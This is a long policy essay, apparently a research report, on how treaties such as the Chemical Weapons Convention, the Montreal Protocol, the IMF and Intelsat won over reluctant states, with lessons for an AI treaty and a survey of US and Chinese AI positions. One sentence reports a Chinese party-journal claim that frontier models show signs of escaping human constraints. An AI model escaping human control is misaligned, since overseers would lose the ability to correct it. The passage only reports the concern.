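The sixteen industry seats resemble the reserved seats on the IAEA's Board. They give a state with a large industry a good chance of always sitting on the Council, but each member has only one vote. Most substantive decisions need the support of two-thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes.

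The treaty assigns the industry seats only "as a rule", and this has not protected Russia. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time running to win an Eastern European seat, losing to Poland and Estonia with 46 votes, according to the Ukrainian report *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (UNN, 2026). *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (Telyashev, 2026) reports that Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council. The complaint has some substance, because fourteen members voting together can block most decisions. Yet Russia has stayed in the organisation without a veto or, for now, a seat.

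### Inspections that go ahead unless the Council stops them

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspections check the sites that members declare. A member that suspects cheating elsewhere can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets the Executive Council block the inspection within twelve hours, but only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Blocking it takes three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

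Under this rule, a member that abstains or stays away helps the inspection go ahead. If inspections instead needed the Council's usual two-thirds approval, fourteen members could prevent one by withholding their votes. A powerful state could probably persuade fourteen members to do that, but it would struggle to get thirty-one to vote against an inspection within twelve hours.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the accused state at least twelve hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The state can then dispute the boundary of the site. It may take up to 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the edge of the site and another 72 to negotiate, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival. Meanwhile, the state must record vehicles leaving the site. Once the inspectors reach the edge, they can watch the exits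 themselves and take air and soil samples.

Inside, the host has a right to "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers. It may limit the chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present, so that a sample does not reveal a company's recipe. If a complex has many sensitive buildings, the host can ask inspectors to enter only some of them, but the inspectors choose which. Whenever the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is hiding nothing illegal. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

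Critics thought this was too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against ratification, counted the United States' dropping of its demand for "any time, anywhere" inspections as a concession. American officials had begun to worry about what foreigners might see at secret American sites. Four and a half days is long enough to remove documents or a small stock of poison, but removing every trace of a production line is much harder.

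### The exemptions Congress wrote

The US Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. In return, senators attached 28 conditions. These barred any payment to the OPCW without Congress's approval, restricted the sharing of American intelligence and stated that the United States could keep its own export controls (U.S. Senate, 1997). They also required an American representative to attend every conference on amending the treaty and vote on each proposal. A single vote against an amendment defeats it, so this condition ensured that the United States could always use the one real veto the treaty gives every member.

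Congress went further in the law that put the treaty into effect in October 1998. *Title 22* of the U.S. Code lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If the owner of a site objects to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant. The code also forbids sending samples taken in the United States to any laboratory abroad.

The warrant rule fits the treaty fairly well, since managed access allows for constitutional limits on searches, but the president's power to refuse inspections conflicts with it. The treaty lets a host protect national security during an inspection but not turn the inspectors away, and a domestic law does not release a state from an international duty. While Congress was still debating the law, Smithson warned in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (1998) that other countries would copy the exemptions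 and use them against American inspection requests. She wrote that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the inspections as they stood because the treaty already protected their secrets.

No president has had to decide whether to refuse a challenge inspection, because nobody has requested one in the United States. Congress's control over funding has mattered more. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million yearly budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The organisation's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December while it assessed its situation. A member loses its vote only when it owes at least two full years' contributions, so a large contributor can do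 a lot of damage before it is penalised.

### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

American chemical companies supported ratification, partly because they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales if it failed. The treaty bans trade with non-parties in the most dangerous chemicals, and from the spring of 2000 it extended the ban to a second list that includes some with ordinary commercial uses. Companies in a country that stayed out would lose customers in every country that joined.

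That threat was credible because the treaty would take effect whatever the Senate did. The treaty needed 65 ratifications and had them by October 1996, including those of Germany and Japan, which have large chemical industries. The United States was the 75th state to ratify, five days before the treaty came into force. Other countries could penalize a superpower for staying out because they controlled a market it needed, and states rarely have that kind of leverage.

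The treaty also required little of the companies, since they did not sell nerve gas, and some had already taken part in trial inspections during the negotiations. American law reassured them further. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so companies need not fear that an inspection will lead to a pollution fine. Inspectors also may not see research, pricing or patent data unless the treaty requires it.

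It is less clear that trade limits brought in the countries of most concern. Smithson listed five likely possessors of chemical weapons that were still outside the treaty in 1998: North Korea, Syria, Egypt, Iraq and Libya. Three have since joined, but when they did, Libya was trying to end its isolation, Iraq had a new government after the American invasion, and Syria faced the threat of air strikes.

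### What the inspectors achieved

By the summer of 2023, members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared on joining, a total given in the blog post *looking ahead adapting verification* (2024). Russia and the United States had owned most of it. Both missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. The other members did not punish them, since both were still destroying weapons under inspection and the delays came mostly from cost and safety. Despite the delays, the treaty got both countries to destroy their entire declared stockpiles, and no nuclear treaty has come close to doing the same with their nuclear weapons.

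No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's 29 years, although the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. The article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syria.

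An accuser has reasons not to request an inspection. It must give the evidence behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence and may demand an inspection in return. When reports emerged that Sudan's army had a secret stock of chlorine weapons, some members chose a milder procedure that gives the accused state ten days to explain itself, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. The OPCW offered Sudan technical help with an investigation. Sudan will lose its Council seat in May 2027, when other African states take over, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

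Wasil and colleagues write that the power to make challenge inspections, among other things, has "played crucial roles" in the success of such treaties. Nobody has used this power, so its role is hard to show. The possibility of an inspection may deter some cheating, but it did not deter Syria.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile the following year. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the work of a joint UN and OPCW team that had named those responsible for attacks. The next year, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify the attackers, and Russia could not block the decision. Syria refused to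 cooperate with the new investigators, but they still blamed its air force, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

The absence of a veto therefore made it possible to establish who was guilty, but it did not make Syria comply. Only the Security Council could impose sanctions that bound every state, and Russia protected Syria there. Inspectors reached the hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them in. In May 2026 they reported dozens of undeclared munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that Syria later destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. Deutsch found that the missing American money might now interrupt that work.

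The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, but the OPCW considered the evidence then available "insufficiently substantiated", according to Wasil and colleagues. FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* reports that in February 2026 five European countries, including Britain and France, accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a chemical weapon. Russia denies such charges and has sent the OPCW about forty notes in three years accusing Ukraine. Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026) reported that Russia hopes OPCW experts will visit in 2027 to look at its evidence. Apparently neither side has demanded a challenge inspection of the other, though both could have.

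### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992.

In 1991 members asked a group of experts, VEREX, to study whether inspection was feasible. A separate group began negotiating the draft protocol in 1995, although Wasil and colleagues attribute it to VEREX. The negotiators borrowed heavily from the chemical treaty. Under the draft, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and face investigations if another member suspected a violation.

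In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the United States could not support the draft and that no redrafting would change that. His main objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a state could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". He also objected that visits would endanger the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies and secrets about American defences against germ weapons. The negotiators worked by consensus, so one state's refusal was enough to block the draft. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate altogether, and the conference reviewing the treaty broke up without a result.

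Supporters of the protocol replied that Mahley was holding it to a standard no inspection system could meet. Visits would make it riskier to hide weapons work inside a declared plant, and investigators could go to undeclared ones. The draft also contained managed-access rules much like those the United States had accepted for chemical weapons inspections. They also said that some of the draft's weaknesses came from American demands to limit what states had to declare.

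The American objections that the protocol was too weak and too intrusive were compatible, since a visit could expose a company's secrets and still miss a weapon. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American officials had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether a terrorist or hostile state could do it. The project supported Mahley's point about hidden plants. It also gave critics a reason to suspect that the United States was protecting its own programme from scrutiny.

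### Why one succeeded and the other did not

Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones. A chemical arsenal large enough to matter in war runs to many tonnes, and making it leaves traces. A biological weapon can start from a single vial, and may be grown in the same tanks that make vaccines. This difference helps explain American doubts about the protocol, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Senate approved the chemical treaty even after being told that intelligence agencies had little confidence in their ability to monitor it.

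Companies also took opposite sides. Chemical producers faced a trade penalty if their country stayed out, while the American drug industry, which opposed routine visits, faced no comparable loss. Drug companies also had more to protect, because a microbe on an inspector's swab may itself be a trade secret.

The order of the bargains probably mattered at least as much. The chemical treaty offered the ban and the inspections together, so a government that refused inspectors also gave up its place in the ban. The United States had already decided to destroy most of its own chemical weapons, and the treaty obliged others to do the same. States had agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, so when the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it kept all the promises other countries had already made to it. That was a much better alternative than it would have had outside the chemical treaty.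 Two cases are too few to tell how much each difference contributed, and a different American president might have bargained for longer.

Wasil and colleagues expect states to tolerate intrusive inspection of AI in proportion to the danger they see. The chemical and biological weapons treaties only partly support this, since a contagious germ could kill far more people than nerve gas, yet governments accepted much less inspection of biology. AI resembles the chemical case in that a large data centre, like a chemical plant, is hard to hide. It resembles the biological case in that the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, and what inspectors would most want to see may be the developer's most valuable secret. Governments have not yet agreed a binding international ban on any kind of advanced AI development, so they can still negotiate limits and inspections as one package. If they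 settle the limits first and leave inspections for later, a state that dislikes inspectors will be able to refuse them without giving up the rest of the agreement.

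## What has been offered to states besides a veto?

Negotiators have offered reluctant states money, extra time, access to markets, and votes in proportion to what they pay in. The ozone treaty of 1987 combined the first three, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined it. The International Monetary Fund and the satellite organisation Intelsat gave the most votes to the states that paid the most, above all the United States. These offers worked when they addressed a state's reason for hesitating. They did not bring the United States into the International Criminal Court, because it worried mainly that the court might prosecute American soldiers.

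### Time, money and a trade ban

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text, reproduced in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the middle of 1998. A developing country could delay each step by ten years, as long as its use stayed below 0.3 kg per person.

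This was a generous allowance. China and India together had about two billion people, so the ceiling would have let them use 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986. Neither joined at first. The delay only postponed their costs, and both governments thought the countries that had caused the damage should pay for the new technology.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the richer members of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) agreed to help poorer members pay to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty's current text commits them to a fund that meets "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of doing without the chemicals, such as converting a refrigerator factory. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined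 in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2025 donors had pledged $5.1 billion, the fund had paid out $3.9 billion, and 144 countries had received help, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, of which $360 million is new money, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The previous budget was $965 million, the largest so far.

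Developing countries also obtained protection against broken promises. If one of them cannot comply because the money has not arrived, it can notify the other members, who may not start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, the nuclear powers' failure to disarm does not entitle a state without nuclear weapons to suspend inspections.

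The donors kept some control of the money through the committee that runs the fund, which has seven developing and seven other countries as members, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). The United States had opposed the fund until shortly before the London meeting, partly because it feared the fund would set a precedent for much larger payments on climate change. The text therefore says that the fund does not prejudge arrangements on other environmental issues.

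Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-parties, and they later extended the ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. The London meeting added a ban on exports to non-parties from 1993. As membership grew, non-parties had fewer countries to trade these goods with. A non-party could escape the ban by proving it kept to the limits anyway, which made the penalty easier to defend as protection of the ozone layer. Members also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided this was not feasible. A similar ban for AI would be at least as hard to apply, because a drug designed with a forbidden model looks like any other drug.

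### Starting the treaty and tightening it

The ozone treaty could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This protected early joiners from restricting their own industries while their main competitors carried on. It also let states with more than a third of consumption block the treaty from taking effect. The European Economic Community and Britain ratified on 16 December 1988, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

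An AI treaty could use computing power in the same way. If it required ratification by states hosting two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, it could probably take effect without China but not without the United States, which hosts well over a third. A fairer rule might explicitly require both countries to ratify.

The treaty's most unusual feature is that members can tighten limits on chemicals already listed without a new round of ratifications. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the decision binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. Under the 1987 rule, the two-thirds also had to represent at least half of members' total consumption, which favoured the industrial countries. The London meeting replaced the consumption requirement with one for a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.

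Suppose 150 developing and 50 industrial countries vote, which is close to the real membership. A decision needs 134 votes, including at least 76 from developing countries and 26 from industrial ones. The developing countries could reach two-thirds alone, but they cannot impose a decision on the industrial countries. Either group can block a decision, but no single country can.

Members adjusted the limits at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original treaty would have let industrial countries use half their 1986 level of CFCs at the end of the century, but the adjustments cut the limit to zero from 1996, apart from essential uses and some production for developing countries. Adding a new group of chemicals, however, takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The trade rules put pressure on the rest by treating a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical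 as a non-party for that chemical.

This arrangement would suit AI rules that go out of date quickly. Members could lower a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which rules apply, without waiting for dozens of parliaments to approve the change. A powerful state would probably accept it only if the treaty limited how far such changes could go, because the burden of compliance could otherwise grow well beyond what its legislature had approved.

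### Why did it work for ozone?

Different tools seem to have persuaded different countries to join the Montreal Protocol. China and India had large home markets and held out for money. South Korea exported cars and electrical goods, and the threat to that trade probably helped persuade it to join in 1992. Scott Barrett, whose models suggested that environmental treaties with many members achieve little, later argued that the trade ban was a main reason the protocol did better.

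Conditions for an agreement on CFCs were also unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth many times the cost, mostly by preventing skin cancers, even if no other country took part. The most powerful state therefore needed little inducement to join. Chemical companies such as DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes. Developers of advanced AI have no comparable substitute to sell if a treaty stops them from training their best models.

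Checking compliance was easier too, because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air. But in November 2026 members discussed a continuing gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the amount in the atmosphere. They encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked for more research, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations. Even so, the Ozone Secretariat puts the overall phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent.

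Payments could help an AI treaty where cost is the obstacle, for example in a country that cannot afford inspectors or secure data centres. They would change little for the United States or China, since the Montreal Protocol's ozone fund has paid out less in 35 years than one of the largest AI data centres costs to build.

Extra time to comply helps a state that accepts the goal but lacks the capacity to reach it. It would be harder to offer in an AI race, because a state allowed to continue development for ten years could overtake the states that had stopped.

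Trade limits can press outsiders to join only if members control something those outsiders want. The United States and a few partners, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so they could put pressure on many countries by restricting access to it. Other states would find it much harder to put that pressure on the United States. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments have some leverage over it, but both depend on American technology, and Taiwan also depends on American weapons.

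### Votes in proportion to money

The IMF, founded in 1944, lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. The United States was going to contribute the most money and was unlikely to let the borrowers outvote it on how that money was lent. Each member therefore pays a quota and receives votes in proportion to it, plus an equal share of the basic votes, which make up about 5 percent of the total.

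A formula guides the size of the quotas:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each item in the formula is the country's share of the world total. As Forethought explains, openness measures payments to and from other countries, variability measures how much foreign income and capital flows fluctuate, and the exponent slightly narrows the gap between large and small economies. Countries bargain over the actual quotas, and many differ widely from the formula's results.

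The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes in the IMF. In November 2026, the IMF's membership page still referred to the quota increases that began in 2016, so the US share has barely changed in a decade. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States cannot block them alone. But changing quotas or amending the founding treaty requires 85 percent of the votes. The United States is the only country with more than 15 percent, so it is the only one that can block these changes by itself, although no clause names it as having a veto. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together hold about 14 percent, just too little to block them.

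Amendments to the IMF's Articles of Agreement originally needed 80 percent of the votes, and the United States had roughly a third. As the American share declined towards 20 percent, members raised the requirement to 85 percent in a reform that took effect in 1978. The United States could then keep reducing its share, and its financial commitment, without losing its veto.

A state can hold a veto and still have little power to get the decisions it wants. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites a finding by Leech, an economist who studies voting power, that the United States has much more power in the IMF than its share of the votes. He measures power by how often a member's vote would change the result. By that measure, American power falls steeply as the required majority rises, because more groups of other members can block what the United States wants.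 If every decision needed 100 percent of the votes, every member would have a veto, and the United States would have no more voting power than Tuvalu.

### Why is it so hard to move votes to China?

China's share of world output rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), but China has only about 6 percent of IMF votes. IMF members review quotas regularly, with limited results.

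| Review | What members agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 14th (2010) | Double quotas and move 6 percent of shares to underrepresented countries | Took effect in January 2016, after the US Congress approved it in December 2015 |
| 15th (2020) | No change in quotas | Left the matter to the next review |
| 16th (2023) | Raise every quota by 50 percent, leaving shares the same | Still waiting for Congress in October 2026 |
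| 17th (not finished) | Principles to guide later talks, endorsed in April 2026 | No new shares yet |

American law requires Congress to approve any change in the American quota at the IMF, so the veto belongs partly to legislators who take no part in the negotiations. Members with 92.86 percent of the votes supported the 2023 quota increase, the IMF (2023) announced. The increase would leave the American share and veto unchanged, but *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still seeking congressional approval nearly three years later. He also wanted a new quota formula before any later realignment.

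IMF members had promised to develop possible approaches to realignment by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the IMF and often criticises it, noted that the members postponed this to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles. The IMF (2026) called the resulting principles a "significant collective achievement", though they did not shift any votes between members.

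The United States is not solely to blame. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) credits it with leading a gradual shift of quotas towards faster-growing economies over the previous 25 years. The US share of votes is also smaller than its share of the world economy. The country could give up only about 1.5 percentage points before losing its veto, so most of any large increase for China would have to come from other countries, particularly in Europe. China would also have a veto if its share of votes matched its share of the world economy.

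China has responded partly by leading the creation of an alternative, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. China holds 26.4 percent of the votes there, and the bank's most important decisions need 75 percent, so China has given itself the kind of veto that the United States has in the IMF.

Weighted votes are a good way to reassure a state that contributes something measurable, so they could work in an AI body that pooled money or computing power. But the voting formula would have to change as countries' abilities changed. The IMF's members have struggled to keep voting shares in line with economic growth, which is much slower than progress in AI. A founding treaty could require automatic recalculation every few years, though states that expected to lose votes would have reason to resist it.

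### How Intelsat's American majority shrank

The United States began with a larger advantage in Intelsat than it now has in the IMF, but Intelsat's founders planned from the start to reduce it. In 1964 the United States led its allies in satellites and rockets, but it still needed foreign telephone authorities, because a satellite link across the Atlantic is useless without a ground station and customers at the other end.

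The first agreements, which were temporary, gave 61 percent of the ownership and votes to Comsat, the private company that represented the United States, 30.5 percent to Western European countries, and 8.5 percent to Canada, Japan and Australia together. These shares explain why important decisions at first needed 12.5 percent of the votes in addition to Comsat's, but only 8.5 percent after sixty days. The United States initially needed some European support, but if the Europeans withheld it for sixty days, the United States could go ahead with only Canada, Japan and Australia.

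New members took their shares from the existing members in proportion, but could hold no more than 17 percent in total. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61 × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6 percent. The United States agreed in advance that its majority could shrink, but it did not risk losing it during the temporary period.

Other countries accepted these terms because they got a working system years before they could have built their own, along with part of the revenue and a say in how Intelsat awarded contracts. They also knew that the members would negotiate permanent rules within a few years. Those rules, which took effect in 1973, tied ownership to use of the system and capped any one member's voting share on the board at 40 percent. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three board members, whatever their shares, so the United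 States could no longer block a decision that nearly everyone else supported. Its share fell to about a quarter by the mid-1980s as other countries used the system more.

Some writers have taken Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project. Its history shows that a leading state may accept less control later in exchange for a quick start and broad participation. The trade was easier because most of the founders were American allies and the main product was telephone calls. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped create a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

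American efforts to protect Intelsat also annoyed some of its partners. When France and West Germany wanted an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite, the United States insisted that they use the satellite only for experiments and not compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition strengthened the European case for building an independent rocket, Ariane. Restrictions on advanced chips could similarly keep a country dependent for a few years while giving it a reason to build its own.

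### When concessions are not enough

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. At the 1998 Rome conference that founded it, the United States obtained several safeguards. The court can take a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. Judges must approve any investigation that the prosecutor starts without a request from a state or the Security Council. The Council can suspend a case for a year at a time. During its first seven years, a new member could reject the court's authority over war crimes by its citizens.

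The United States still voted against the treaty, along with China, Israel and four others, while 120 states voted for it. The United States had wanted cases to require the Security Council's approval, which would have let it veto them. Under the rule the conference adopted, the Council has to vote to stop a case, so the United States needs eight other members to agree and none of the other four permanent members to veto. The court can also try a citizen of a non-party for crimes committed on a member's territory. American troops were serving in dozens of countries, and officials feared politically motivated prosecutions.

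President Clinton signed the treaty on the last permitted day, in December 2000, but advised his successor not to send it to the Senate until the United States had resolved its objections. In 2002 President Bush's administration announced that it would not join. Congress then authorised the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans whom the court detained. Staying out did the United States little harm, since the treaty does not ban trade with non-members. The United States pressured members by cutting military aid to some that would not promise to shield Americans from the court. It has also imposed sanctions on the court's judges and prosecutors.

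The safeguards did work for France, which used the seven-year exemption when it joined in 2000 and gave it up in 2008. So the American refusal does not prove that concessions are useless when soldiers are at risk. The United States might have joined if other states had given it control over which cases went ahead, but the court could then never have tried an American without American consent. Many states preferred a court without the United States, and the court now has about 120 members.

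The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, is a similar case. Forethought suggests that the United States stayed out because developing countries would not accept weighted voting. In 1994 other states rewrote the rules to offer the United States a guaranteed seat in a group of four major consumers, any three of which could block a decision. Clinton signed that agreement too, but the full Senate has never voted on it. In 2012 thirty-four senators, just enough to prevent ratification, declared their opposition. Much of that opposition came from a general dislike of giving an international body authority over American companies, and the guaranteed seat did not address this objection.

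Fear of military disadvantage is even harder to overcome with concessions. A country that cheated on an AI treaty might threaten its rivals with better weapons and cyberattacks, whereas cheating on the ozone treaty exposed rivals to cheaper refrigerators and a little more ultraviolet light. Money would not make up for the military threat, and extra votes would not help a government find out what its rival was building. Other countries might punish the cheat with a trade ban, but perhaps only after it had gained a decisive lead.

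Rivals have accepted military limits when each could see the other doing the same. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km and to admit each other's inspectors. Each got the destruction of the other's missiles, not money or extra votes. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned.

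## What do the United States, China and other states want on AI?

The United States wants to keep its lead in AI and opposes international rules that could slow its companies. China wants access to advanced chips and says the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance. Most other countries have no frontier developers. They mainly want access to the technology and a part in writing the rules. Britain and several other European states want checks on dangerous systems but can't impose them on the United States or China.

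| Party | Main interests | What it could offer | What it has resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Keeping its lead, preventing AI-assisted attacks | Oversight of the leading developers, chips | A governing role for the UN, strong regulation |
| China | Catching up, keeping AI under control | Oversight of its own developers, rare earths | Export controls, rules made by small groups of rich countries |
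| European Union | Protecting safety and rights | Access to a large market | Russia's UN draft of November 2026 |
| Britain | Safety, influence over the rules | Expertise in testing models | A 22-state call for mandatory testing |
| States without frontier developers | Access, money, a say | Broad support, refusing to host developers who flee the rules | Being left out of negotiations |

### The United States

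The United States has hardened its position at the United Nations since March 2024, when it led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. More than 120 states co-sponsored the resolution, and it passed without a vote (Mills 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

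Trump's remarks in November 2026 were slightly more open to limits on AI. In *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). These statements are compatible if guardrails are measures that place little burden on American companies, but they leave hardly any room for a body that could stop a company from training a model.

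The American lead is short by one measure. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best public closed models, which are American. A government should want to bargain now if it expects its lead to shrink, but wait if it expects AI to make the lead permanent. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who handles AI talks with China, seems closer to the second view. He has described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which makes giving it up for an agreement look like a loss of security.

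### China

China's official position dates from its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for governance within the UN framework and opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" refers mainly to American export controls. According to Mills, China issued another statement in October 2026, the Xiong'an Vision, which again asked for UN-centred rules and offered developing countries more cooperation on open-source AI.

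UN-centred governance would suit China whatever its views on AI safety. China can often find a majority in the General Assembly, and its Security Council veto protects it from UN sanctions. The United States has the same veto but loses many Assembly votes.

Chinese officials also say they fear losing control of AI. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement by AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. In Shenzhen, Xi said China and the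 United States should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A country that is behind has reason to want the leader to slow down. If that were China's only motive, its interest would fade as it caught up, whereas a real fear of losing control of AI would grow as its own models became more capable. The *Qiushi* essay is some evidence of real fear, since a party journal has little need to alarm its own readers to influence Washington, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

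China's offer of open models is hard to reconcile with that fear. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, neither the developer nor an international body can take it back. If China agreed to restrict the release of dangerous models, it would give up part of what makes its approach attractive to poorer countries.

### What came of the US–China talks

The two governments held the talks they had planned in mid-2026. The talks have produced a continuing dialogue and an agreement to create a warning channel, but no limits on AI development and no inspections.

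Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May. Bessent said the aim was a protocol of best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In September, the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the first session took place during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In meetings with Chinese officials that month, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents.

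At their Washington summit a few days later, the two leaders accepted the idea. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts in which their governments described it. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. It claimed that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text called it an "AI Dialogue". The difference is minor, but a treaty would need one text with definitions that both governments accept.

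Details of the channel remained vague two months later. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

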